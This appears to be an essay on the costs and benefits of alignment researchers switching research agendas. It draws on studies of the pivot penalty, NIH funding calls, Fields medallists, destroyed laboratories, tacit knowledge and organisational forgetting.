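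If the penalty comes from lost expertise, a researcher can reduce it only by learning, but if it comes from readers who ignore unfamiliar names, the work itself may be as good as before. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, a *Nature* editorial on the study called for institutions to encourage and celebrate exploration. Better incentives would help with prejudice or timidity, but they wouldn't give researchers the expertise they lack in a new field.

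Hill and colleagues tested the role of reputation by comparing papers that the same researcher published in the same journal, where the audience is roughly the same and knows the author equally well. The penalty for changing topic was 26% smaller than in the comparison across all of a researcher's journals, so they could attribute only part of it to a change of audience.

Even 26% may overstate the effect of reputation. Editors accept papers partly for their quality, so a weak paper in an area new to its author may never appear in the author's usual journal. Looking only at papers in one journal therefore removes some of the differences in quality as well as those in audience.

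The second clue is how papers combine ideas, as measured by the journals they cite. Some pairs of journals are cited together more often than chance would predict, and others less often. Hill and colleagues call a paper novel if its most unusual pairs are rarer than chance would predict, and conventional if its typical pair is more common than in most papers. Earlier research had found that the most influential papers tend to be both, with a few unusual pairs among mostly common ones.

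Papers with large pivots were often novel but rarely conventional. Hill and colleagues infer that researchers who move far bring new combinations but lack a grounding in the combinations that specialists already know to work. That grounding resembles the tacit knowledge that newcomers lack, although a list of cited journals is a crude way to detect it.

Most of what makes distant work less successful doesn't show up in how papers combine journals. Among papers of middling conventionality, adding both novelty and conventionality to the analysis reduced the penalty for distant work by only about 3%. Novel papers seem to have done slightly better than others once pivot size was taken into account. Readers may well reward a new combination and still give less attention to an author who has moved a long way to make it.

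### Objections to the study

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, commissioned one evaluation of *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports that the evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the result. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) lists four concerns: the benefits of pivoting need more study, rewards may arrive late, journals' preferences may have changed, and journals may be a poor stand-in for fields.

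The published version deals fairly well with two of these. The penalty is similar whether citations are counted over two, five or ten years, which means that slow recognition within a decade doesn't explain it. The penalty also remains when the calculation uses 154 fields instead of 40,225 journals, though only 5% of papers then have a pivot above 0.5.

Changing preferences are harder to rule out. Comparing papers from the same field and year removes general changes in how much people cite, but not a growing preference for familiar authors, which would make the penalty steeper in the way the data show.

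A more basic objection is that citations are not the same as value. A paper that persuades five people to drop a hopeless approach might attract few citations but be worth a great deal to alignment. Hill and colleagues also checked two other outcomes, and found that patents with larger pivots raised their owners' share prices less on the day of issue and that papers with larger pivots were less likely to support a later patent. Neither outcome measures benefit to society, and none of the outcomes, including citations, measures progress towards safer AI.

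The most serious problem for anyone planning a switch is that the measure doesn't distinguish a brief excursion from a lasting move. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example writes a second paper in the new area, citing the same journals in the same proportions as the first. Their recent work now includes the first new paper, so the second is compared with four citations to A, six to B and four to C, and its pivot size is only about 0.18. If they stay, their later papers will soon count as small pivots, and any successes will be counted in the small-pivot group, which has the high hit rate.

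The penalty thus measures entry into a new topic. It covers the first paper or two of a lasting switch, along with many papers by researchers who went straight back to their old topic or contributed one technique to a colleague's project. These researchers never intended to learn the new field, so the penalty probably overstates the early losses of someone who did. It also misses the time when a switcher publishes nothing because they are still reading. The hit rate for the largest pivots is 30% of the rate for the smallest, but this ratio can't be used as the transfer share in the model, because it compares successes per paper, while the transfer share is a fraction of monthly output.

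### Evidence that outsiders help

Other research has found unusually good work by outsiders. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a subfield after a leading life scientist dies early. Such a death changes who dominates the subfield, and its timing has little to do with the state of the science.

The scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield afterwards, while people who had never worked with the scientist published more. In a working-paper version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues examined 452 deaths and found that the increase averaged 8.6%. The additional papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leaders of a subfield while the star was alive.

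Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, built a model that predicts which keywords and which cited journals will appear together in a paper or patent, and applied it to tens of millions of documents. Documents with combinations the model rated as unlikely were more often in the top 10% by citations. These combinations came most often from scientists in one field who published a solution for readers in a distant one.

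Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted in open contests involving more than 12,000 scientists. The judges did not know who had submitted each solution. Solvers were more likely to win if their expertise was further from the field of the problem.

Blind judging removes the reputation effects that complicate the citation studies. But solvers in a contest face few of the difficulties of switching fields. The company has already chosen the problem and described it in terms outsiders can understand, and it judges whether the answer works. Solvers enter only if they think they have something to offer, and they can return to their normal work the next day. The contests show that an idea from a distant field can be the right one, but entering one has little in common with spending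 a year learning to choose good problems in a new field.

Arts and Fleming (2018), in *Paradise of Novelty—Or Loss of Human Capital?*, followed individual inventors through their patents to look for both effects in the same people. They found that when inventors entered a new field, their patents became more novel and less valuable on average. Working with people who already knew the field reduced the loss in value. Of the four studies, this one comes closest to measuring a switch, and its results are consistent with the pivot penalty.

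### Whether the findings conflict

The studies mostly address different questions. Hill and colleagues start with everyone who moved and ask how their papers did. Shi and Evans start with surprising papers, and Jeppesen and Lakhani with people who already had a solution to submit. Surprising successes can often come from outsiders even if most outsiders don't succeed.

Azoulay and colleagues measure the benefit to a subfield, which can be positive even when the average mover loses. If 100 researchers each write one paper in a distant field, at a 2.2% hit rate, instead of one close to home, at a 7.4% hit rate, the field they enter gains about two hits and the fields they left lose about seven. Someone who studied only the field they entered would correctly find that the outsiders had benefited it.

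Which of those losses matter depends on who is deciding. For someone who cares only about making AI safer, the physics papers a physicist no longer writes after moving into alignment are almost no loss, but the interpretability work a researcher gives up to move to scalable oversight counts in full. Stories about physicists who brought new ideas to alignment therefore support recruiting physicists more than they support moving people between agendas.

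Large pivots could still match small ones in average value if their rarer hits were more valuable. At the raw hit rates, a hit from a large pivot would have to be 3.4 times as valuable as a hit from a small one. If the gap in hit rates is 45% smaller, as it was when researchers were compared with themselves, 1.6 times would be enough.

Citations don't support the idea that large pivots lead to bigger successes, though. At higher thresholds, up to the top 0.1%, papers with small pivots are still three to seven times as likely to qualify as papers with large pivots. If the rare successes of outsiders compensate for their failures, the benefit must be one that citation counts don't measure. Outsiders may, for example, open an area in which other people then do the famous work. That is still a hypothesis, and the Unjournal evaluator thought this benefit needed more study.

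### Physicists who stay close to what they know

Researchers' choices also indicate what they expect to lose by changing topic. Gautheron (2023) studied 2,094 high-energy physicists between 2000 and 2019, using 186,162 abstracts to work out how each physicist divided their effort between topics and how that division changed.

The method comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the problem of moving piles of earth into holes with the least work. Given the piles, the holes and the work each move takes, one can calculate the plan that takes the least work overall. Gautheron solved the reverse problem, treating physicists' earlier topics as the piles and their later topics as the holes, and inferring from the moves they made which moves took little work.

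For example, suppose topics A and B shrink while C and D grow, all by the same amount. If nearly everyone leaving A goes to C, and nearly everyone leaving B goes to D, those moves are probably easier than going from A to D or from B to C. The popularity of C and D doesn't explain the pattern, because both would have grown just as much if everyone had made the other two moves. Gautheron found that the effort of learning new topics shaped how the physicists redirected their research, and that this let them go on using what they already knew.

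This is useful evidence that learning costs influence real decisions, but it doesn't measure them in months. A change of topic can also appear to have a high learning cost because the new topic offered no jobs or because physicists found it dull. And people decide based on the costs they expect, which may differ from those they would have experienced.

### Doctoral students who change discipline

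People at the start of their careers have little reputation or specialised knowledge to lose, so if those losses caused the whole penalty for changing topic, they should hardly suffer from it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023.

In 38.5% of the applications, the programme was in a different subject from the applicant's last degree. Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between subjects on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing the words in published abstracts from each. The average distance for applicants who changed subject was 0.305. Hill and colleagues used a different scale, so their numbers can't be compared directly with these.

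Applicants who changed subject had slightly lower grades. Among applicants with similar records who applied to the same programme in the same year, an average-sized change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15% (a relative fall of 5.3%). A recommendation from somebody in the new field may remove about three-quarters of this reduction, though the result was statistically significant under only two of the three ways of measuring the distance between subjects.

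The students' progress after admission is more relevant to ramp-up time. Students who had made an average-sized change graduated at a rate 10.7% lower at any given moment, which doesn't mean that 10.7% fewer of them graduated. If the rate were constant and everyone eventually finished, they would take about 12% longer on average, or seven extra months on a five-year degree. But doctoral students tend to finish at around the same point, which would shorten the delay, and some of the difference may come from students who left without a degree.

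Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference in how many papers the students published or how often others cited them. The students who had changed subject were also no more likely to be in the top fifth of their group on either measure, so there was no sign that changing subject occasionally led to much higher publication or citation counts.

These students made a lasting move, unlike many of the researchers in the pivot penalty data, and their publication record looks about as good as everyone else's. That is some evidence, though not strong, that people who stay in a new field catch up. Admissions committees may have chosen only the most promising of those who changed subject, so Xiang and colleagues think the true penalties are probably more severe. They also matched students to publications by name and counted students they couldn't find as having published nothing, which makes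 small differences harder to detect.

The slower graduation suggests that changing discipline sets people back even when they have no established career to give up. But Xiang and colleagues point out that they can't show the change of subject caused the delay. A taste for novelty could make a person both more likely to change subject and less likely to finish a degree.

### Applying this to alignment

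These methods are hard to apply to alignment because its researchers publish mostly at conferences and on preprint servers, and the measure of pivot size handles both badly. The database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a researcher who cites the latest proceedings may appear to have changed topic when they haven't. Three of the ten fields in which larger pivots went with *more* hits are small areas of computer science, and Hill and colleagues suspect that the treatment of proceedings explains this. Preprints cause the opposite error, because the database can treat a preprint server as a single venue. Two papers on quite different agendas that both cite mainly preprints might therefore look almost identical.

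Applying the penalty to alignment therefore means extrapolating from other sciences, and there are reasons to adjust it both up and down. Most alignment agendas have a short literature, so newcomers have less to catch up on. If the penalty has grown steeper since 1970 because knowledge has accumulated, it should be mild in a subfield only a few years old. Moves between alignment agendas are also often shorter than moves between disciplines, so the smaller penalties for short moves are probably the right ones to use.

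The age of an agenda is a poor guide to how long it takes to learn, because much of what researchers need may come from an older field. In 2020 nobody had more than a few months' experience of COVID-19, yet researchers from neighbouring subjects generally did better than those from distant ones. A virologist who had worked on coronaviruses in camels, for example, already had years of relevant experience. Similarly, a complexity theorist has a head start on the proofs behind debate, even though the alignment literature on debate is short.

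Small fields also have few leading figures. In the life sciences, outsiders seem to hold back from a subfield while a star dominates it. If the same happens in alignment, an agenda that depends on one or two well-known people may receive fewer new ideas than it could use. A researcher who switches to that agenda with a different approach might be unusually valuable, but might also find it unusually hard to get others to consider that approach. A funder who wants it may have to support it for longer than the first few papers would justify, because the penalty for changing topic falls on those papers.

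## Natural experiments with funding, prizes and destroyed laboratories

Funders can pay researchers to enter a neglected subfield, and the amount it takes gives some idea of what the move costs. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards most of its grants in open competitions where scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for a particular subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist a short distance from earlier work. Unlike a retraction, a targeted call doesn't make the scientist's old topic any worse.

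### The price of a small move

Funding calls differ in subject and in how much money they offer, and each is closer to some scientists' work than to others'. Myers examined which of more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call led to an application. About one in 1,800 did. The analysis compares each scientist's decisions about different calls, so lasting differences between scientists in how often they apply for grants don't distort it.

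Myers measured distance with the algorithm that PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, uses to suggest related articles. It gives each topic in a document a weight of λ√(1/f), where f is the topic's frequency across all documents and λ increases with how often the document mentions the topic. To score the similarity of two documents, it multiplies each topic's weight in one by its weight in the other and adds up the results. Sharing a rare topic therefore tends to raise the score more than sharing a common one. If one topic is a hundred times rarer than another and λ is the same for both, its weight is ten times as large in each document, so sharing it adds a hundred times as much to the score.

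For a virologist whose last paper tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, an average next project would be a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV that infects monkeys. A project one standard deviation closer would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and one a standard deviation further away would be a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

Myers estimates that the virologist would give up the dengue trial for the average project only if expected grant funding were four times as high, through either four times the chance of winning or an award four times as large. Both projects involve testing vaccines against viruses in monkeys, so even a small change of topic would require a large increase in expected funding.

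A larger sum also attracts more rivals, which makes a call less appealing and hides some of the effect of the money. Myers therefore estimated how many rivals an applicant would expect by adding up every scientist's predicted chance of applying to each call. After accounting for these rivals, Myers still found that a difference of one standard deviation in similarity changed the chance of applying three to six times as much as a difference of one standard deviation in money, depending on how similarity was measured. Most of the effect of similarity is at the very top of the range. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

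The fourfold price covers much more than learning. Myers points out that redirecting research can require new equipment, often costing over $100,000 apiece, and that scientists have preferences about what they work on. Career risk probably matters too, since a scientist who takes a grant in a new area may have a weaker publication record when they next apply for a job. NIH staff told Myers that they often use calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. If scientists were avoiding those subjects for other reasons, the price includes compensation for those reasons too.

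Grant money also differs from income because it pays for staff and materials, and quadrupling it is unlikely to make a project four times as attractive. So the price can't be converted into months of lost work, and it doesn't mean that scientists who move lose three-quarters of their productivity. It also reflects what scientists expect to lose by moving, before they have tried it.

In practice, first-year NIH awards from targeted calls were about 9% larger than open awards in the same area and year, and about 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Both differences are far short of four times as much, probably because the calls mostly attract scientists whose work is already close to the topic.

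However, Myers concludes that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the additional cost. In one simple comparison, winning a targeted grant raised the average impact of the journals a scientist published in by about 16%, compared with 8% for an open grant, although a difference of that size could easily be chance. Both figures were about 7% after Myers adjusted for differences in applicants, projects and competitions. On this measure, any advantage of targeted grants seems to come from who applies for them.

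So a funder who wants more people to work on the proofs behind debate would do better to write a call for proposals that complexity theorists recognise as their own subject than to offer interpretability researchers a large bonus. The complexity theorists would need less persuading and would probably have less to learn.

### Mathematicians after a major prize

A prize can also change what people work on, by making it safe for them to follow their curiosity. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) studied winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics. The medal is awarded every four years to two to four mathematicians, who must not have turned 40 before that year began.

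They compared 47 medallists with 86 contenders, mathematicians who had won at least one of six other major prizes but never the medal. The main comparison uses only the 43 contenders whose early work received the most citations per year. Luck had some influence on who won the medal. The number of medals depended partly on how much money the fund held, and one contender, Oded Schramm, was about three weeks too old for the 2002 medal.

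Between the ages of 20 and 39, the medallists and the 43 contenders published almost equally often, at about 3.4 papers a year. After the prize, the medallists published 0.9 to 1.4 fewer papers a year than would be expected from their own earlier record and the contenders' output, a fall of roughly 20%. The result hardly changed when Borjas and Doran instead compared the medallists with mathematicians who had given a plenary lecture at the field's main congress.

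The medallists also began to work on less familiar subjects. The American Mathematical Society sorts papers into 73 fields. Borjas and Doran took the two fields in which each mathematician had published most before the medal year, added the 15 fields most closely related to each, and counted any paper outside these fields as a move. Before the medal year, about 5% of papers were moves for both the contenders and the medallists. Afterwards the share rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists.

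To find out what a move costs, Borjas and Doran measured the time between each paper and the same author's previous one. The gap was between 0.16 and 0.23 years longer when the new paper was a move, or about two to three months. They then worked out how much of the medallists' decline this could explain:

1. Winning the medal raised the share of papers in unfamiliar fields by about 15 percentage points. At four papers a year, that is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 more unfamiliar papers.
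2. Each took about 0.2 years longer, so the moves used up 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years of work every year.
3. Losing 12% of working time should reduce output by about 12%, which is half of the 24% decline they found in one version of the main comparison.

"Half" is a rough figure. With the lowest and highest of their estimates for medallists, the same calculation gives between about a third and three-quarters of the decline. The rest may come from leisure, higher standards, or the many invitations medallists receive to give speeches and sit on juries.

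Those distractions, more than the need to learn a new subject, could also explain the medallists' longer gaps before unfamiliar papers. But the contenders, who had no medal to distract them, had about the same extra delay, which makes it more likely that the unfamiliar subject is the cause.

At four papers a year, these mathematicians average three months between papers, so the 2.4-month delay nearly doubles the gap. Someone who wrote one paper at a time would produce papers on unfamiliar topics at about 56% of their usual rate. In the model of switching, a researcher with s = 0.3 and τ = 6 months averages the same 56% over the first six months in a new agenda. The match is partly luck, because mathematicians work on several papers at once, so the gap between two papers isn't the time spent on the second.

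Borjas and Doran fixed each mathematician's home fields at the medal year, so a tenth paper on biology counts as a move just as the first one does. Pivot size, by contrast, adjusts as someone settles into a new area. Their delay is an average over early and late papers in the new area, so if mathematicians speed up as they learn, the first few papers take longer than that average.

The medallists' papers also became less influential within mathematics. Papers from after the medal received about 11 fewer citations each than the comparison predicts, and medallists were more likely to have a year in which nobody cited what they had published. But the data include only citations from a limited set of journals, mostly in mathematics, so they would miss much of the influence of a mathematician who moved into biology or economics.

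Some changes of subject were very valuable. Stephen Smale, who won the Fields Medal in 1966 for work on many-dimensional shapes, also studied oscillators such as pendulums and springs, and this work helped to lay the mathematical foundation of chaos theory. Borjas and Doran present it as exploration after the medal, though Smale had begun it earlier. They name two other medallists who took up applied subjects far from their original fields, but three well-known successes are weak evidence of how such moves usually turn out.

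It is hard to generalise from medallists. They are exceptionally able, and many probably chose new subjects because they enjoyed them, whereas an alignment researcher would normally move to do more good. Still, once the medal has secured their reputations, they change subjects much more often than before, and much more often than equally able colleagues. Some of those colleagues may be staying put because a few years with little published work would harm their careers. If so, a long contract could help an alignment researcher change agenda as much as teaching them the new subject would.

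### Scientists who lost their equipment

The virologists and the mathematicians kept what they had built up in their old subject. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) studies scientists who lost theirs in an accident. In January 2002, for example, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz destroyed the contents of two cancer research laboratories. The university put the damage at $4 million, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was a collection of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

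Baruffaldi and Gaessler found 102 such events between 1980 and 2012, including fires, natural disasters, vandalism and equipment failures. They left out accidents that seemed to result from a scientist's own carelessness, and any in which scientists were killed or injured. They matched each of the 244 affected laboratory heads with a scientist elsewhere who worked in the same area and had a similar publication record and career stage. Before the accidents, the two groups' output followed the same trend.

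Afterwards, the affected scientists published 16% fewer papers than their matches, or 0.62 fewer a year. The drop was 18% when papers were weighted by the standing of their journals. The average scientist showed no sign of recovering even 20 years later. A 16% loss over 20 years adds up to more than three years of output.

There is good evidence that the lost equipment caused this. Scientists in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage published as much as before, as did those with losses below $100,000. The fall was also much larger for papers that listed the laboratory head as last author, which in most sciences is the person who provided the laboratory and materials. Baruffaldi and Gaessler found no signs that career moves, staff changes or damaged reputations were responsible.

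Scientists who lost only generic equipment, which they could buy again, had at most a dip in output during the first two years. Output fell lastingly for scientists who lost some specialised equipment or materials that they had made themselves for a particular line of research, such as instruments or genetically engineered animals. Their later papers also contained more new keywords, a sign that they had changed direction.

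Most laboratories that lost specialised equipment also lost generic equipment, and their financial losses tended to be larger. The size of the loss could therefore explain some of the difference between the groups, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because about 35% of the laboratories with damage of at least $100,000 had lost only generic equipment.

### Why older laboratories recovered

Scientists in older laboratories changed research direction and recovered, while those in newer laboratories kept their direction and did not recover. Laboratory age was measured by how long the head had been at the institution. Among scientists who had lost specialised equipment, only those in older laboratories recovered, and they also changed direction the most.

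Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain this with a model in which a scientist's tools can keep them on a topic after a better one has appeared. Let A₁ and A₂ be the productivity of the old and new topics, C the stock of specialised tools for the old topic, and G the stock of generic equipment. Two more numbers matter: θ is the rate at which equipment and topics go out of date, and β is how strongly output depends on specialised tools. The scientist should change topic only if

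A₂ > A₁[(θC + G)/G]^(β+1)

Suppose θC is a quarter of G and β is 0.5. The new topic must then be 40% more productive for the move to be worthwhile, because the scientist would have to spend time building new tools. If a fire destroys all the old tools, C is zero, the bracket equals 1, and moving to any more productive topic is worthwhile. A scientist whose alternative topic was just under 40% more productive would eventually produce nearly 25% more after the fire than if it had never happened.

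While the old tools still worked, the time needed to replace them outweighed the later gain, so that gain doesn't show that the scientist should have moved earlier or that the fire was good for them. The fire removed the reason to stay, much as a worn-out machine gives a firm an occasion to change its product. The same hysteresis appears in models of firms entering and leaving markets.

A laboratory's age is only a rough measure of whether its tools are out of date. Heads of older laboratories may also have more money and collaborators, which Baruffaldi and Gaessler acknowledge could have helped them recover. The scientists who changed direction were also not chosen at random, so they may have been the ones with the best alternatives.

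The accidents also differ from an ordinary switch because the scientists could keep using their knowledge of the old topic. Someone who changes agenda often stops using both their tools and part of their knowledge. But a planned switch allows time to prepare, and the old tools are still there if the switch fails.

### Lost people and bombed buildings

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how the dismissal of scientists under the Nazis and the Allied bombing of universities in the Second World War affected science in Germany and Austria. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations at first, and the drop persisted. Losing 10% of its physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

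The two studies are compatible if a department can recover even when its members don't. Waldinger followed departments, which can hire new people and refit their buildings, while Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individuals, who have limited time to rebuild. Bombing also destroyed a lot of generic equipment, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler found that losing such equipment harms individuals only briefly too.

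Waldinger found that dismissing star scientists caused much larger losses, because stars attract other successful scientists. An alignment team that changes agenda should therefore include the people who may leave in its estimate of switching costs. If a senior researcher who attracted others to the team leaves because the new agenda doesn't interest them, that could do more lasting damage than having to replace all the team's tools.

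### Code, data and trained models

An alignment team's specialised stock includes test environments, labelled datasets, trained models and tools, such as Google DeepMind's for sparse autoencoders. The accidents suggest that a researcher planning a switch can mostly ignore generic equipment, such as processors, and should ask how long it would take to replace the specialised stock with something equally useful for the new agenda.

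Alignment teams can often replace their research materials much faster than laboratory scientists can. Nobody could copy the genetic strains lost in the Santa Cruz fire, but a team can copy code in seconds, and a team that changes agendas can start with whatever others working on the new one have released.

In the model of switching, shared tools can greatly reduce K, the time needed to rebuild tools and data. If the researcher in the first example had to spend a year building tools from nothing, K would be 12 instead of 2, and the switch would take about 58 months to break even instead of 25. Each month of building that shared tools save shortens the time to break even by more than three months. A funder who wants people to be able to move between agendas could therefore get good value from paying someone to maintain and document each agenda's tools.

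Sharing also reduces what the field loses when somebody leaves. Colleagues can keep using a dataset after its maker moves on, so the maker's private loss is larger than the loss to alignment as a whole. But the maker must be free to release it. A researcher who changes employer may have to leave behind code and trained models, which a company may keep secret for commercial or security reasons.

Specialised tools in alignment probably also go out of date quickly. A sparse autoencoder is trained on the internal activity of one model, so a team that wants to study a newer model usually has to train another. A test that every new model passes is no longer much use for comparing them. Like the older laboratories, teams with ageing tools have less to lose by changing direction. A team already considering a switch may lose least by making it just before it would have to rebuild its tools anyway.

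Copied code can still be slow to use, because its author may never have written down which settings matter, which results are probably bugs and which shortcuts are safe. A newcomer has to learn these things by making mistakes or asking the author.

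## Studies of knowledge that cannot be written down

The settings and shortcuts that programmers never record are small examples of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) credits this idea to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi.

Collins (1974) argues in *The TEA Set* that even school algebra depends on knowledge that cannot be written down. A pupil can learn in a week to get all the x's on one side of an equation. They must also know that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, that it may have a different value in the next problem, and that a capital X may mean something else. Anyone who tried to write out all these rules would end up listing every past use of x, and the list still wouldn't determine how to interpret the next use.

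A researcher who plans a switch can list the code and data they will leave behind, but not the judgments they make without noticing. The loss of those judgments is therefore the easiest to leave out of an estimate. The best evidence of it comes from people who had the documents and still could not do the work.

### Laboratories that copied a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser, known as the TEA laser, that worked at atmospheric pressure, where an electrical discharge normally collapses into an arc. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

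In the summer of 1971, Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a particular type of laser. He interviewed their members, and later those of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that learned to build a working laser had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one. Twice, people tried to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

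In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gave an example of what the written sources lacked. A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from the capacitor to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would know to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

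Builders also needed to know what didn't matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. But another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that conversation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

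Some of the missing information could have been written down. The laboratories were competing, and a member of the Canadian one admitted that a published article never contains enough for anyone else to repeat the work. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the builders didn't fully understand their own lasers, and one builder had four contradictory theories of how they worked.

Collins acknowledged that the laser case suited his argument unusually well, because the technique was experimental and so new that scientists had learned little about it in training. Theorists seldom report relying on informal contact. Collins suspected that they rely on it without realising, but he had no way to observe this. His laser study is therefore a better guide to interpretability or evaluations than to the mathematical theory of agents.

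The delay can be much longer than six months. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly its vibrations die away, about 20 years before anyone in the West repeated the result, in 1999. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

An alignment team entering a new agenda would probably learn more from a few weeks alongside a group already working on it than from a few more weeks of reading. The team should learn from people who have done the work themselves, since a junior researcher who has run debate experiments may be more help than a research manager who has read every paper on debate.

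### Weapons designers who stopped testing

Nuclear weapons designers have far better documents than the laser builders had, but they still depend on judgment. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes his research with Graham Spinardi at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design these weapons. The designers they interviewed used computer programs of up to a million lines, but the programs left out some of the physics. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion's yield came within 25% of it.

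Designers filled the gap with judgment about what would work and which parts of a program to trust. One designer tried to write all of this down in a classified textbook and couldn't. Interviewees thought that a new designer, even one with a background in the relevant physics, needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

In 1958 the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years. Designers who remembered the period said that they and their colleagues came to rely on and trust their computer programs more, especially as some senior staff left. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that they had severely underestimated how much the decay of tritium affects an ageing weapon, which cast doubt on many weapons in the arsenal.

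The designers had become more confident when they had less reason to be, since without tests they had no way to find out that they were wrong. A researcher who has recently changed agendas is in a similar position until some of their own choices have had time to succeed or fail.

These witnesses had a motive to stress judgment, since many opposed a permanent test ban that threatened their work. They also designed weapons with little margin for error, and MacKenzie accepts that simpler bombs leave more room for it. So he and Spinardi looked at how other countries had learned to build bombs.

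The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet team a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb. The team still took four years to build its own version, slightly longer than the original project took. Much of that time went into creating an atomic industry, but the project's leader recalled that his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments anyway.

However, other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, even though most of these programmes had little personal contact with an earlier one. People can evidently rebuild tacit knowledge without a teacher if they have enough time and money. It also helps to know that the task is possible, and nobody yet knows whether many alignment goals are.

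### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft factories

Economists have measured how fast production skills fade. A common method treats a firm's experience as a stock:

Eₜ = λEₜ₋₁ + qₜ

where E is experience, q is the month's output and λ is the fraction of last month's experience that the firm keeps. The traditional learning curve simply adds up everything the firm has ever made, which amounts to assuming that λ is 1.

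In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found that the knowledge American shipyards gained through production in the Second World War depreciated rapidly. Total past output significantly overstated how much of that knowledge lasted.

If λ is 0.75, only 3% of the stock is left after a year without production, and a yard building at a steady rate never has more than four months' worth of experience. If λ is 0.96, 61% is left after a year, and steady production can build up 25 months' worth. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the wartime records in the US National Archives and found much slower forgetting than earlier studies had. The shipyards are therefore better evidence that organisations forget than of how fast they forget.

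In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (1999) found that experience depreciates in aircraft production too, and that only part of it carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. Moving to a new generation is more like changing research agendas than an idle shipyard is, because the firm keeps working in the same trade on a new product.

These estimates can't be used directly for a researcher, but they give a range to try. A firm can lose knowledge when its workers leave, while a researcher who changes agenda keeps what they remember. Shipbuilding is also more repetitive than research, and its output is easier to count. On the other hand, someone who returns to an alignment agenda after a year away has to catch up on a year of other people's results as well as recover old skills.

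Forgetting matters most to a switcher who may want to go back, but it is a weak reason to refuse a six-month trial. In the earlier example of a risky agenda, the expected gain was 9.8 months of output for a researcher who could return after six months at full productivity. If their productivity in the old agenda instead fades by 4% a month while they are away, and they relearn it with a ramp-up constant of six months, they return at 78% of full productivity and the expected gain falls to about 9.2 months. If it fades by 25% a month, they return at 18% and the gain is about 7.4 months, which is still more than twice that of a researcher committed to staying in the new agenda.

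### Research taste and slow feedback

In alignment, research taste develops slowly because a researcher may wait months to learn whether an idea was good, while a bug in an experiment can show up within minutes. Nanda advises newcomers that feedback takes weeks for some intermediate skills, such as deciding what to prioritise or when to give up on an approach. In half a year, a researcher might debug hundreds of experiments but learn only once or twice whether they chose a good problem.

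Early progress in a new agenda is therefore a poor guide to how long good judgment will take to develop. A researcher who is producing clean plots six weeks after switching has shown that they can learn the fast skills, and Nanda's timetable for beginners, which runs in weeks, mostly covers those skills. Even a good first paper may be weak evidence of the researcher's own taste. Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, sensibly recommends relying on a mentor to choose the first project or two, but the early results then partly reflect the mentor's judgment.

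The switching model can show how misleading this might be. Suppose a switcher starts at 30% of full productivity. Half of the missing 70% is practical skill, which they learn with a ramp-up constant of 2 months, and half is judgment, with a constant of 18 months. After three months they would be at 63%.

A single learning curve fitted to that progress would give a ramp-up constant of about 4.8 months and predict 94% after a year, but the switcher would actually be at 82%. If the new agenda is 30% more valuable than the old one and replacing tools takes two months, the curve would predict breaking even at about 21 months, but it would actually take between 32 and 33.

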